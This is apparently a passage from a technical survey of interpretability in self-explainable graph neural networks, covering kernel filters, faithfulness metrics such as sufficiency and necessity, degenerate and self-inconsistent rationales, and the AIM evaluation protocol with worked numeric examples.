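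Filters in deeper layers are harder to read. In the first layer, the features of a filter's nodes can stand for atom types, so a chemist can label a node "mostly carbon". In the second layer, each feature is the response to a first-layer filter, so a node might stand for "high on filter 7, low on filter 12", and a reader would have to interpret every first-layer filter to make sense of it. On NCI1, KerGNN gains 6.2 points with three layers instead of one, but the added filters are harder to read. Even the first layer may not show atom types, because KerGNN can apply a linear map that mixes the input features before the first comparison. RWGNN also transformed the node features in its tests on real data.

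The classifier can bypass the filters too. KerGNN's readout includes the sum of the original node features, which for a molecule is the number of atoms of each type. If these counts are enough to predict the label, the classifier can do so whatever shape the filters take. Anyone who wants the filters to explain the prediction should leave this sum out and check how much accuracy drops.

The original evidence that filters are interpretable is mainly visual. Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis planted five kinds of motif, such as stars and grids, in random graphs and trained RWGNN to detect them. They show two filters for each dataset and point out properties the filters share with the motifs, such as cycles of length 4 for the grid. However, they used no node features, so the response for each walk length is the number of walks in the input multiplied by the number in the filter. The responses of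 different filters therefore contain the same information on different scales, and a single edge would work as well as a grid. This means RWGNN can't have used the filters' shapes to detect the motifs.

Cosmo and colleagues repeated this experiment with GKNN and a Weisfeiler-Leman kernel. The filters with the strongest responses look much like the planted motifs, apart from a few missing or misplaced edges, and their responses are highest around the motif. On MUTAG, they also set the response of one filter at a time to zero and measured how much the loss increased. This shows which filters the model relies on, but not which part of a filter's shape matters.

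To measure the resemblance rather than judge it by eye, Lee and colleagues trained filters, without class labels, to be as similar as possible to graphs with known patterns. On chains of triangles with coloured nodes, filters based on RWGNN's kernel never recovered either of the two patterns and often gave all nodes the most common colour. With two filters and a kernel that matches every node along a walk, training recovered the more common pattern in 82% of runs. On a harder set of graphs in which every node has three neighbours, even the better kernel's filters were on average 3.9 edits away from the true graph. Filters trained to classify may behave differently, since they need to capture only the features that separate the classes. In a 2026 study, Proszewska and Siddharth measured the explanations of trained KerGNN and GKNN classifiers and used the results to design a new kernel network,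 XGKN.

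## Testing whether the explanation drives the prediction

Cosmo and colleagues checked which filters GKNN relies on by setting one filter's response to zero and measuring the effect. Rationales can be tested the same way, by changing the rationale or its complement, running the model again, and seeing whether the prediction changes. The resulting score depends heavily on which changes the tester makes, and it means little without a baseline.

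### Sufficiency and necessity as numbers

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, show that the common measures of faithfulness share one form. Let $R$ be the rationale of a graph $G$, and let $\Delta(G, G')$ be the change in the model's output when $G'$ replaces $G$. Then

$$\mathrm{Suf}(R) = \exp\big(-\mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_R}[\Delta(G,G')]\big), \qquad \mathrm{Nec}(R) = 1 - \exp\big(-\mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_C}[\Delta(G,G')]\big)$$

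The distribution $p_R$ keeps the rationale and changes the complement, and $p_C$ does the reverse. The measure $\Delta$ can be a 0 or 1 for whether the label changed, the change in the predicted label's probability, or a divergence between the two sets of class probabilities. A larger rationale is usually more sufficient but less necessary, so Azzolin and colleagues combine the two scores in a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower score.

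The familiar measures are special cases that leave out the exponential. For the two that test sufficiency here, lower values are better.

| Measure | Property | Change to the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Fid⁻ | sufficiency | delete the whole complement |
| RFid⁻ | sufficiency | delete random edges of the complement, many times |
| Fid⁺ | necessity | delete the whole rationale |
| RFid⁺ | necessity | delete random edges of the rationale, many times |

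A full test of one graph takes five steps:

1. Turn the edge scores into a definite rationale, for example the six highest-scoring edges.
2. Change the complement many times, run the whole model on each result, and average $\Delta$.
3. Do the same with deletions from the rationale.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for random subgraphs of the same size.
5. Report both sets of scores, with the choice of $\Delta$ and the kind and number of changes.

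"The whole model" includes the extractor. A classifier that receives only the rationale would pass any sufficiency test if tested alone, because changes to the rest of the graph never reach it.

Suppose a network predicts "house" whenever a graph contains a triangle. In the house-and-tree graph, three of the 16 edges form the triangle under the roof. The table gives the probability that the prediction changes.

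| Rationale | Keep only the rationale | Delete all of it | Delete each edge with probability 0.3 | Delete one edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| triangle, 3 edges | 0 | 1 | 0.66 | 1 |
| house, 6 edges | 0 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| whole graph, 16 edges | 0 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| 6 random edges | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

The first column of numbers tests sufficiency and the others test necessity. Deleting the whole rationale gives the triangle and the full graph the same perfect score, although 13 of the full graph's edges are irrelevant. Deleting each edge with a fixed probability doesn't distinguish them either. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, in general, Fid⁺ and RFid⁺ do not depend on how many irrelevant edges a rationale contains. Deleting a fixed number of edges does penalise larger rationales.

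The last row shows why a baseline is needed. Deleting all six randomly chosen edges gives a Fid⁺ of 0.79, so a score of 0.8 would not be evidence that an extractor had found anything.

With the first and last columns as inputs, the combined score is 0.77 for the triangle, 0.56 for the house and 0.29 for the whole graph. The triangle explains this network perfectly, but 0.77 is the highest score possible when $\Delta$ is 0 or 1, because necessity cannot exceed $1 - e^{-1}$, or 0.63. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* states that necessity reaches 1 when every change alters the prediction, but its formula doesn't allow this.

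### Choosing the changes

The number of deleted edges should not depend on the size of the individual graph. Azzolin and colleagues give the example of a rationale with two edges, only one of which matters, and a tester who deletes rationale edges equal in number to 10% of the graph's edges. If the graph has 10 edges, the tester deletes one rationale edge, which is the important one half the time. If it has 20, the tester deletes both and so always removes the important one, although the rationale is the same. Azzolin and colleagues therefore set the number of deleted edges as a share of the average graph size in the dataset.

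They tried this on GSAT with Motif2, a relative of *GOOD*'s Motif dataset. When the rationale grew from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, their necessity score fell from 54 to 34 (out of 100), while RFid⁺ rose only from 18 to 21. But they deleted 30% of the average number of edges, which is still too many for small motifs. A BA-2motifs graph has about 26 edges, so the test would delete about eight, enough to remove the whole motif. Deleting one or two edges would be better there.

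Sufficiency depends on the kind of change as much as on the amount. Suppose the same triangle-detecting network is given a five-node cycle attached to a tree. It detects no triangle, so it predicts "cycle", and the rationale is the cycle. Deleting tree edges cannot create a triangle, so the rationale passes every deletion test. Replacing the tree with a wheel, which contains triangles, changes the prediction to "house", so the rationale is completely insufficient by this test.

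Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for some models and graphs, two choices of changes can give scores that differ by the full range of $\Delta$. The effect was milder in their experiments. On shifted Motif2 graphs, CIGA had the highest sufficiency of three models when the changes included swapped complements (85, against 83 for LECI, a related method). LECI had the highest when the changes were only deletions (88 against 86). The standard deviations were between 3 and 9, so neither ranking is certain.

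### Graphs the model has never processed

All these tests run the model on graphs that may be unlike any in its training data. If every training graph has a base, a house without one is out of distribution, and a changed prediction may only mean that the network handles such graphs badly. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, consider Fid⁺ the more vulnerable measure. The encoder processes rationales during training, which helps with Fid⁻, but in most designs it is never trained on graphs with their rationales removed.

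One response is to delete only some of the edges at a time, as RFid⁻ and RFid⁺ do, so that each altered graph stays closer to the original. Azzolin and colleagues trace these metrics to Zheng and colleagues, among others. However, a small deletion may leave enough evidence for the same prediction. Swapping in complements from real graphs keeps both parts similar to the training data, but their combination may not be.

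Tai and colleagues instead retrain the classifier for ten epochs on the altered rationales, with the extractor and encoder frozen. This test can show whether a rationale still contains enough information to predict the label, but it is weaker evidence about the original model, because the retrained classifier may use that information differently.

Random subgraphs of the same size are a useful baseline here too, because they differ from the training graphs about as much as the rationale does. If the rationale preserves the prediction far more often than they do, unfamiliar input alone can't explain the gap.

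### Rationales against random subgraphs

Christiansen and colleagues used such a baseline for four self-explainable GNNs. GISST learns importance scores for edges and features. ProtGNN compares the whole graph with prototypes, and the two versions of PIGNN compare individual nodes with them. PIGNN+P uses the prototype layer from ProtoPNet, while PIGNN+T uses a layer that separates different concepts.

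The datasets were BBBP, MUTAG, a version of BA-2motifs with 30 nodes per graph, and BaMS, where the label depends on whether a graph contains exactly two of three motifs (a house, a wheel and a grid). Christiansen and colleagues measured the change in whether the prediction is correct:

$$\mathrm{Fid}^- = \big|\mathbb{1}\{\hat{y} = y\} - \mathbb{1}\{\hat{y}^{R} = y\}\big|, \qquad \mathrm{Fid}^+ = \big|\mathbb{1}\{\hat{y} = y\} - \mathbb{1}\{\hat{y}^{C} = y\}\big|$$

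The model's prediction is $\hat{y}$ from the full graph, $\hat{y}^{R}$ from the rationale alone and $\hat{y}^{C}$ from the complement alone. Each cell shows the score of the model's rationale, then the score of a random subgraph of the same size, averaged over five runs.

| Measure and model | BBBP | MUTAG | BA-2motifs | BaMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid⁻ (lower is better), GISST | 0.29 / 0.21 | 0.31 / 0.41 | 0.14 / 0.32 | 0.20 / 0.27 |
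| Fid⁻, PIGNN+P | 0.07 / 0.20 | 0.26 / 0.59 | 0.59 / 0.50 | 0.54 / 0.54 |
| Fid⁻, PIGNN+T | 0.14 / 0.22 | 0.40 / 0.51 | 0.21 / 0.57 | 0.46 / 0.56 |
| Fid⁻, ProtGNN | 0.14 / 0.23 | 0.10 / 0.18 | – | – |
| Fid⁺ (higher is better), GISST | 0.16 / 0.20 | 0.50 / 0.38 | 0.51 / 0.52 | 0.42 / 0.39 |
| Fid⁺, PIGNN+P | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.42 / 0.52 | 0.01 / 0.50 | 0.54 / 0.54 |
| Fid⁺, PIGNN+T | 0.30 / 0.27 | 0.37 / 0.40 | 0.58 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.56 |
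| Fid⁺, ProtGNN | 0.21 / 0.20 | 0.34 / 0.20 | – | – |

The rationale is more sufficient than a random subgraph in 11 of the 14 cases. It is more necessary in only seven, and in four of those the difference is 0.03 or less. The paper concludes instead that the models are better at necessary explanations, but this reverses the two terms as the paper defines them.

Christiansen and colleagues also measured unfaithfulness, a score from 0 to 1 based on how far the class probabilities shift when the model receives only the rationale. ProtGNN's rationales scored 0.00 on MUTAG, the best possible result, but so did random subgraphs, because the model's probabilities hardly changed whichever part of the molecule remained.

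ProtGNN has no scores for the two synthetic datasets because it reached only 51% and 64% accuracy on them. Liu and colleagues later trained it to 99.6% on BA-2motifs, so the training setup probably caused the low accuracy. The node features in these datasets include the number of triangles at each node. If the tester cuts edges without updating those features, a single node from a house motif can reveal the label, and a random subgraph would then score better than its structure alone justifies.

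Christiansen and colleagues conclude that it is hard to assert that self-explainable GNNs are faithful by design. They suggest that prototype models are faithful to their prototypes but not to subgraphs of the input. Testing this requires changing the prototypes' scores, as Liu and colleagues did, instead of deleting edges. Christiansen and colleagues did not include DIR or KerGNN in their study. Including KerGNN would first require a rule for turning its node values into a subgraph, and the result would depend on that rule.

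### How the complement reaches the classifier

If an ordinary GNN's functions are injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs, any change to the graph changes the output at least slightly. Azzolin and colleagues prove that under the strictest version of the test, the only faithful explanation is then the entire graph or, in node classification, everything in the graph that can affect the node's prediction. Such an explanation doesn't show what the network learned. Models with a separate extractor and classifier can do better, provided that the classifier depends only on the rationale.

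Azzolin and colleagues list four design choices that help to ensure this:

- The classifier starts from the original node features. The extractor's vectors already contain information from the whole graph.
- Edges outside the rationale have a weight of exactly zero, so they carry no messages.
- The final pooling covers only the rationale's nodes, or at least weights nodes by their importance.
- Message passing stays between neighbours. A "virtual node" linked to every other node, for example, would mix the rationale with the complement.

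DIR drops low-scoring edges outright, but the version in *GOOD* breaks the first rule by passing on the extractor's vectors.

Soft masks break the second rule. A soft mask gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1, and the classifier processes the entire weighted graph. As with ProtGNN+, a drawing of the explanation can leave out a low-weight edge even though the classifier still receives that edge's message and can amplify it in the next layer.

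Some of these models aren't trained to give unneeded edges low weights. With GSAT's usual default of 0.7, unneeded edges still pass on 70% of each message at the ideal optimum. According to Azzolin and colleagues, GMT, the model from *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2024), uses a loss of the same form. Tai and colleagues measured an average edge weight of 0.74 for GSAT on BA-2motifs, where the house makes up less than a quarter of the edges. The average was 0.89 for GAT on Mutagenicity.

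A model's prediction from a soft mask can also differ from its average prediction over the subgraphs that the mask represents. Tai and colleagues note that most of these models train on subgraphs sampled according to the mask's edge weights but predict on the weighted graph. Suppose a unit in the classifier outputs $\max(0, s-1)$, where $s$ is the sum of the weights of a node's edges, and the node has two edges with weight 0.5. On the weighted graph, $s$ is 1 and the unit outputs 0. If training keeps each edge with probability 0.5 and gives kept edges weight 1, the unit outputs 1 when both edges are kept, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise, so its average output is 0.25.

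CAL's final classifier combines the rationale with the graph's own complement at prediction time, so it effectively uses the full graph, as Tai and colleagues point out. The edges CAL highlights therefore don't restrict the information used for the prediction.

Following the four rules doesn't always help in practice. Azzolin and colleagues added the missing ones to GSAT, GISST, RAGE, LECI and CIGA, all of which pair an extractor with a classifier. They did not test DIR, ProtGNN or KerGNN. Some of the clearest effects were these, with both scores in percent:

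| Model and dataset | Added rule | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIGA, Motif2 | pool over the rationale | 38 → 54 | 46 → 45 |
| LECI, coloured digits | pool over the rationale | 48 → 58 | 26 → 58 |
| CIGA, Motif2 | original features | 38 → 49 | 46 → 53 |
| CIGA, coloured digits | original features | 36 → 49 | 23 → 13 |
| RAGE, BaMS | exact zeros | 33 → 46 | 96 → 97 |
| GSAT, Motif2 | exact zeros | 61 → 24 | 92 → 53 |

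Restricting the pooling is the safest of these changes. It raised faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases and left it unchanged in four, excluding two datasets where a subgraph seems to offer no advantage. Exact zeros are risky because gradients pass through them poorly. In one experiment, they cut GSAT's accuracy on Motif2 from 92% to 53%. In another, on shifted Motif2 graphs, they raised it from 75% to 86%, but faithfulness fell in both experiments.

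Most changes made the scores worse on two datasets, a molecular one and the sentences of SST2. A plain GIN reached 69.7 and 79.7 on them, close to the best specialised models (71 and 83). If the label depends on most of the graph, forcing a model to rely on a small part removes information needed to predict the label.

### Why a correct rationale may not generalise

The leaks also affect invariance. Suppose the extractor selects exactly the house on every base. If the base still influences the prediction through a soft mask, a new base can change the prediction even though the rationale is correct. Azzolin and colleagues prove that a model whose rationale is exactly the invariant part is still not invariant unless the rationale is strictly sufficient.

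They also bound how much the model's fit can change between familiar and shifted data. In simplified form,

$$\big|\bar{p}_{\mathrm{id}} - \bar{p}_{\mathrm{ood}}\big| \le \mathbb{E}\big[k_1 \lambda_{\mathrm{topo}} + k_2 \lambda_{\mathrm{feat}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{suff}}\big]$$

Here $\bar{p}$ is the average probability the model assigns to the correct label, on familiar (id) or shifted (ood) data. The first two terms on the right measure how far the rationale's edges and features are from the invariant part, and $\lambda_{\mathrm{suff}}$ measures how much the output changes when the complement changes. Each $\lambda$ is the sum of its values on the two kinds of data, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on how sensitive the network's output is to changes in its input.

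Wu and colleagues checked the edges DIR selects against a known motif, which tests whether the explanation is invariant but not whether it is faithful. In a comparison of LECI, CIGA and GSAT on three motif datasets, models with a higher combined score for invariance and faithfulness had a smaller gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance (a correlation of −0.83). This correlation rests on few data points, and a small gap doesn't imply good performance, since a model that does equally badly on both kinds of data has no gap.

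### Smallest subgraphs that hide the rule

A rationale can pass the sufficiency test and still mislead a reader about the model's rule. Suppose a model answers "yes" when every node in the graph is red. On an all-red graph, the smallest subgraph that gets the same answer is a single red node. An extractor trained to find small rationales would select that node, and a reader would probably conclude that the model answers "yes" whenever the graph contains a red node.

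Azzolin and colleagues call such a smallest subgraph a trivial explanation in the preprint of *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, and a minimal explanation in the published version. They compare it with a prime implicant explanation, a subgraph $R$ with two properties:

1. Every graph between $R$ and the full graph $G$ gets the same label as $G$.
2. No smaller part of $R$ has property 1.

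The first property rules out the single red node. Azzolin and colleagues let a subgraph contain a node without its features, so someone could add back a second node without its colour, and the answer would become "no". A prime implicant therefore has to include the colour of every node. The two kinds of explanation compare as follows:

| Rule | Smallest subgraph with the same label | Prime implicant |
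|---|---|---|
| the graph contains a house | a house | a house |
| every node is red | one red node | all nodes, with their colours |
| every node has an edge | one edge | edges that together reach every node |
| more red than blue nodes (5 red, 3 blue) | one red node | four red nodes |

Azzolin and colleagues prove that every trivial explanation is a prime implicant when the graph satisfies a rule of the form "there are some nodes such that...", such as a rule that a motif is present. For rules about all nodes, or about which type is more common, trivial explanations and prime implicants can differ. Collecting trivial explanations from many graphs doesn't solve the problem, because two different rules can produce the same collection. "Some node is red" and "every node is red" do so on the graphs where they agree, even though their prime implicants differ.

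A rationale has a perfect sufficiency score exactly when it contains a prime implicant of the prediction, and a non-zero necessity score exactly when it overlaps with every prime implicant. A rationale that marks only one of two houses is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

Prime implicants are large and take a lot of computation to find. In the house-and-tree graph, at least eight edges are needed to reach all 15 nodes, so the explanation contains at least half of the graph's 16 edges. Checking whether the six edges of the house are enough means running the model on 1,024 graphs, one for each subset of the other ten edges. With 20 other edges, as in BA-2motifs, the number of graphs exceeds a million.

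Azzolin and colleagues therefore propose to keep small subgraphs for motifs and to handle other rules separately. Their dual-channel GNN runs a self-explainable GNN next to a simple linear model,

$$g_2(G) = \sigma\Big(W \sum_{u \in G} x_u\Big)$$

where $x_u$ holds the features of node $u$ and $W$ holds trainable weights. With colours as features, the sum counts the nodes of each colour, so a reader can translate the weights into a rule such as "more red than blue". A small network combines the channels and learns which to use.

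They tested the idea with GISST, GSAT and their own SMGNN, a model that penalises large rationales. The table gives SMGNN's accuracy in percent. In RedBlueNodes, the label depends on which colour is more common. In TopoFeature, it depends on whether the graph contains a cycle and at least two red nodes, and in GOODMotif it depends on a motif.

| Dataset | SMGNN | Dual-channel | Without the linear model | Without the GNN |
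|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedBlueNodes | 99 | 100 | 50 | 99 |
| TopoFeature | 95 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| GOODMotif | 93 | 93 | 93 | 34 |

The model used the right channel in each case. On TopoFeature, the linear model responded when a graph had at least two red nodes, and the GNN detected the cycle. Accuracy rose from 55% to 93% on one kind of shifted TopoFeature graph and from 75% to 98% on the other. On shifted GOODMotif graphs, accuracy rose from 65% to 82% in one test but fell from 62% to 43% in the other.

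Gains on real data were at most 2 points. On Graph-SST2, the dual-channel versions of GSAT and SMGNN relied on the linear model alone and still scored one point higher than the originals. A sum of word features is apparently enough to predict the sentiment of these sentences, which may be why DIR's complements also predicted it so well. The experiments did not include DIR, ProtGNN or KerGNN.

### Rationales that carry a code

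An extractor that reads the whole graph can predict the label itself and encode it in its choice of nodes. Suppose the label is whether a graph contains a house or a cycle, and every graph also has one green and one violet node, both unrelated to the label. The extractor can select only the green node when it finds a house and only the violet node when it finds a cycle, and the classifier learns that green means "house". The model is perfectly accurate with a single-node rationale, so the loss is as low as it can be, but the rationale contains none of the evidence for the label.

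Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, call these explanations degenerate. They show that many self-explainable GNNs can reach the optimal loss while producing them, that an attacker can plant them to hide the use of a sensitive attribute, and that they also arise without an attacker.

Common tests can miss this trick. If the extractor still selects the green node when given only that node, Fid⁻ is perfect. Deleting a few tree edges also leaves the prediction unchanged. To expose the trick, a test has to remove the house but keep the green node, because the extractor then picks the violet node and the prediction changes. The paper's new measure, EST, therefore tests sufficiency by changing the complement in several ways instead of one.

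Azzolin and colleagues' study is the only one in this section that tested DIR, and it also tested GSAT and SMGNN. The table gives the percentage of DIR's degenerate explanations that each measure rejected. "Swap" is sufficiency with complements from other graphs.

| Dataset | Fid⁻ | Fid⁺ | RFid⁻ | Swap | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | 32 | 27 | 8 | 3 | 48 |
| MNISTsp | 93 | 55 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
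| MUTAG | 70 | 4 | 75 | 99 | 97 |
| SST2P | 50 | 9 | 5 | 12 | 49 |

No older measure works on every dataset; swapping complements, for example, catches 99% of the cases on MUTAG but only 3% on RBGV. EST is the best or within two points of the best in every row, though it still rejects only about half of the cases on RBGV and SST2P. A rationale that fails one of these tests is suspect, but a bad rationale can still pass if the test doesn't make the changes that would expose it.

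### Feeding the rationale back

Another check, which takes less computation, is to run the model on its own rationale. An extractor that selects the house from the full graph should select it again when given only the house. Let $M^{(1)}$ be the edge weights from the first pass and $M^{(2)}$ those from the second, whose input is the graph weighted by $M^{(1)}$. The average difference between them measures self-inconsistency.

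In *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue that if the rationale and the full graph give the same prediction, the extractor should return the same rationale for both. That doesn't strictly follow, because two different rationales can lead to the same label. The reverse is safer. When each edge is either kept or removed, an extractor that returns the same rationale for both graphs gives the classifier the same input, so the prediction stays the same. But an extractor that keeps every edge is also perfectly self-consistent, so checking self-consistency can't replace a test of necessity.

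On datasets with known motifs, Tai and colleagues found that the weights of motif edges stay stable while those of some background edges change. Their earlier paper, *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), traced a related problem to loose limits on the size of the rationale. Under a loose limit, the extractor can give high weights to edges that aren't needed for classification, and these edges differ between models trained from different random starting points.

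According to the follow-up study, the direct cause is that the extractor computes an edge's weight from the vectors of its two end nodes, which depend on the surrounding edges. In the second pass, the surrounding edges have new weights, so the vectors change and the edge's own weight can change too.

Tai and colleagues suppose that only some edges are affected because the network learns a firm signal to keep or drop some edges but no signal for others, whose weights follow their surroundings. If so, a tighter limit on the rationale would push more background edges into the "drop" group, until the limit became so tight that even motif edges lost their signal.

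Tai and colleagues' evidence comes from SMGNN on BA-2motifs. With a weak size penalty, the weights of background edges changed more than those of motif edges when their neighbours' weights changed. At the strongest penalty, motif edges were at least as sensitive as background edges by some measures, and accuracy had dropped from at least 95% to 81%. This fits the hypothesis, but they acknowledge that they infer the groups from behaviour and can't observe them directly.

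The two 2026 papers propose different repairs. The first freezes the encoder after normal training and fine-tunes the extractor and the classifier with the extra loss $|M^{(1)} - M^{(2)}|$. The second needs no training and lowers each weight according to its instability:

$$\tilde{m}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\ (1 - \eta\,|m^{(1)}_{ij} - m^{(2)}_{ij}|)\, m^{(1)}_{ij}\big)$$

Suppose a motif edge scores 0.70 and then 0.65, while a background edge scores 0.80 and then 0.30. The original weights rank the background edge first. With $\eta = 1$, the new weights are about 0.67 and 0.40, so the motif edge ranks first. Any $\eta$ above 0.27 would reverse the order. Tai and colleagues found that 0.5 or 1 usually works well, and that very large values also suppress motif edges.

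They tested both repairs on GAT, CAL, SMGNN and GSAT. AUC measures how well the weights rank motif edges above other edges. Fid⁻ here is the percentage of predictions that change when the model receives only the rationale.

| Model and dataset | Measure | Original | Adjusted weights | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT, Benzene | AUC | 90.7 | 92.2 | 92.8 |
| GSAT, Benzene | Fid⁻ | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
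| GAT, Mutagenicity | AUC | 91.7 | 93.1 | 81.8 |
| GAT, Mutagenicity | Fid⁻ | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| GAT, Mutagenicity | average edge weight | 89% | 74% | 100% |

The last three rows show the loophole in practice. Fine-tuning made GAT keep nearly every edge. This gave it perfect consistency and a perfect Fid⁻, but its ranking of the edges got worse. Adding a penalty on the size of the rationale fixed this and raised the AUC to 98.3, with an average weight of 10%.

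With a GIN encoder, adjusting the weights raised the AUC for all four models on all four datasets. The largest gain was 3.9 points, and the adjustment added 4–6% to the computation. Averaging the explanations of five separately trained models, the remedy from the 2025 paper, adds about 400%, and the two methods work well together.

These gains are in plausibility, however. Fid⁻ improved in some cases and worsened in others, most clearly for CAL with a different encoder on Benzene, where it rose from 6.2 to 14.8. Tai and colleagues attribute the worse scores to unfamiliar graphs and the measure's bias toward large rationales. If a builder adjusts only the displayed weights, the explanation also becomes partly post-hoc, because the classifier made its prediction from the old weights. Feeding the adjusted weights to the classifier avoids this but may change the prediction.

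Neither paper tested DIR, ProtGNN or KerGNN. Tai and colleagues consider ProtGNN's subgraph-selecting variant similar to the size-limited models they tested. DIR's extractor also scores edges after message passing, so the same cause applies to it, and its fixed share $r$ adds a second. With $r = 0.375$, DIR keeps six of the 16 edges of the house-and-tree graph. If a user feeds those six edges back, DIR keeps about two of them, so the second rationale must differ from the first even if the first was exactly the house. A fair check for DIR would hold the number of edges constant or compare the edge scores before DIR discards any edges.

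## Comparing prototype and kernel networks under one protocol

To choose between ProtGNN and KerGNN, a builder needs comparable scores for both. Proszewska and Siddharth designed AIM (accuracy, instance level and model level), a set of ten measures, for this purpose. They applied it to ProtGNN, the kernel networks KerGNN and GKNN, and the message-passing networks GIN and GAT, then used the results to design their own kernel network, XGKN.

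### Why drops in the logits don't compare

Many faithfulness scores measure how much deleting part of the graph lowers the logit of the predicted class. This works for ranking explanations of one trained model, but not for comparing models, because each has its own output scale and decision boundary.

Suppose a positive logit means "house", and deleting the house lowers the logit from 8 to 2 in one network and from 1 to −1 in another. The first network's logit falls three times as far, but only the second network's predicted label changes. The second network also has the larger drop in probability, 0.46 compared with 0.12. Multiplying the first network's logits by ten would make its logit drop ten times as large without changing any predicted label.

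Proszewska and Siddharth therefore record only whether the predicted label changes. They also turn every explanation into a set of nodes and compare two sets by intersection over union (IoU), the number of nodes in both sets divided by the number in at least one. In the house-and-tree graph, an explanation that marks the five house nodes and five tree nodes has an IoU of 0.5 with the house.

### The ten measures

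In AIM, a concept is a graph filter or a projected prototype. All scores run from 0 to 1, and the researchers flip some so that higher is always better.

| Measure | What the tester does | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| A1, accuracy of instances | compare the marked nodes with the known motif | high IoU |
| A2, accuracy of concepts | find the concept closest to each known motif | few edits between them |
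| I1, sufficiency | keep the marked nodes and a random half of the others | label stays |
| I2, necessity | delete the marked nodes and a random half of the others | label changes |
| I3, robustness to nodes | replace the features of about a tenth of the unmarked nodes | same nodes marked |
| I4, robustness to edges | remove about a tenth of the edges outside the explanation and add a few new ones | same nodes marked |
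| I5, consistency | explain again under other conditions, such as a new random initialisation | same nodes marked |
| M1, correctness of nodes | replace the features of about half of each concept's nodes | different nodes marked |
| M2, correctness of edges | add or remove each possible edge of a concept with probability 0.5 | different nodes marked |
| M3, redundancy | correlate the concepts' scores over all graphs | low correlation |

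A1 and A2 measure plausibility. A2 counts only the best concept for each motif, so a model with sixteen filters gets a perfect score if one is a house, one is a cycle and the other fourteen are random shapes.

Like Fid⁺, I1 to I5 don't penalise an explanation for being too large. Proszewska and Siddharth deliberately left out sparsity, because a very small explanation can omit features that matter. I2 also has no random baseline. It deletes half of the unmarked nodes along with the marked ones, which may be enough to change the label whatever the explanation contains.

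In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) include a random baseline in pertinence, their measure of faithfulness. They delete edges in the order the explanation ranks them and record the model's output after each deletion, stopping when the label changes or after 100 deletions. They repeat this with random orders. The score is the share of steps at which the explanation's order gives the lower output. For example, if the outputs are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in the explanation's order and 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7 in a random order, the score is two thirds.

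Nerini and colleagues use pertinence to compare post-hoc explainers, but it should also work across models because it compares each model only with itself, so rescaling the logits doesn't change the score. In about two million explanations from eight explainers, they found that several popular methods were stable but had very low pertinence.

The model-level tests M1 and M2 are AIM's most original part. If a network uses its concepts, damaging them should change which nodes an explainer marks. M2 flips every possible edge in a filter with probability 0.5. This in effect replaces the filter with a random graph, because each pair of nodes then has an even chance of being linked, whatever the original filter looked like.

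Both tests need a control that AIM lacks. Some explainers rely on random sampling and mark different nodes each time, which raises M1 and M2 even if the concepts have no influence. Explaining the undamaged model twice would show how much of the change comes from the explainer.

Anyone who implements M3 should check its scale. The printed formula adds the correlations of $m(m-1)/2$ pairs of concepts and divides by $m(m-1)$, so it gives half the average correlation. A set of identical concepts would then score 0.5 instead of 0.

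### SHAPExplainer: from concepts back to nodes

A1 and I1 to I5 require a set of marked nodes, which neither ProtGNN nor the kernel networks provide. Proszewska and Siddharth therefore built SHAPExplainer, which divides the credit for a prediction among the concepts and then distributes each concept's share among the nodes.

The first step uses Shapley values. A concept's Shapley value is the average change in the output when its score moves from a typical value to the actual one, taken over all orders in which the concepts could make this move. If $z_i$ is the total response of concept $i$, $\phi_i$ is its Shapley value and $S_{vi}$ is its response at node $v$, the credit of the node is

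$$w_v = \sum_i \phi_i\, \frac{S_{vi}}{z_i}$$

Suppose a kernel network has one house filter and one cycle filter, and its last layer computes the logit for "house" as 0.4 times the house total minus 0.2 times the cycle total. On typical graphs, the totals are 5 and 2, so the typical logit is 1.6. A new graph with four nodes has totals of 10 and 4 and a logit of 3.2. The house filter gets a credit of 0.4 × (10 − 5) = 2.0, and the cycle filter gets −0.2 × (4 − 2) = −0.4. The nodes receive these shares:

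| Node | House response | Cycle response | Credit from house | Credit from cycle | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| b | 3 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| d | 0 | 2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The total credit is 1.6, which equals the difference between the new logit and the typical one. A softmax then turns the credits into importances of 0.48, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12. The last step removes the least important nodes, up to a chosen share $p$ of the total importance. With $p = 0.3$, it removes nodes c and d, leaving a and b as the explanation.

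The softmax makes the explanation depend on the scale of the logits again. Doubling all the logits would leave every label the same but change the importances to 0.71, 0.17, 0.08 and 0.04. With the same $p$, only node a would remain in the explanation.

SHAPExplainer is a post-hoc method, although it explains a self-explainable model. It runs after the prediction, which doesn't depend on the nodes it marks. The model's classifier determines the credit for each concept, but the researchers chose the rule that divides this credit among nodes. For kernel networks, the rule assigns a whole neighbourhood's response to its central node. For ProtGNN, it credits every node of the subgraph that best matches a prototype. Assigning credit to nodes is the inexact step that Christiansen and colleagues warned about.

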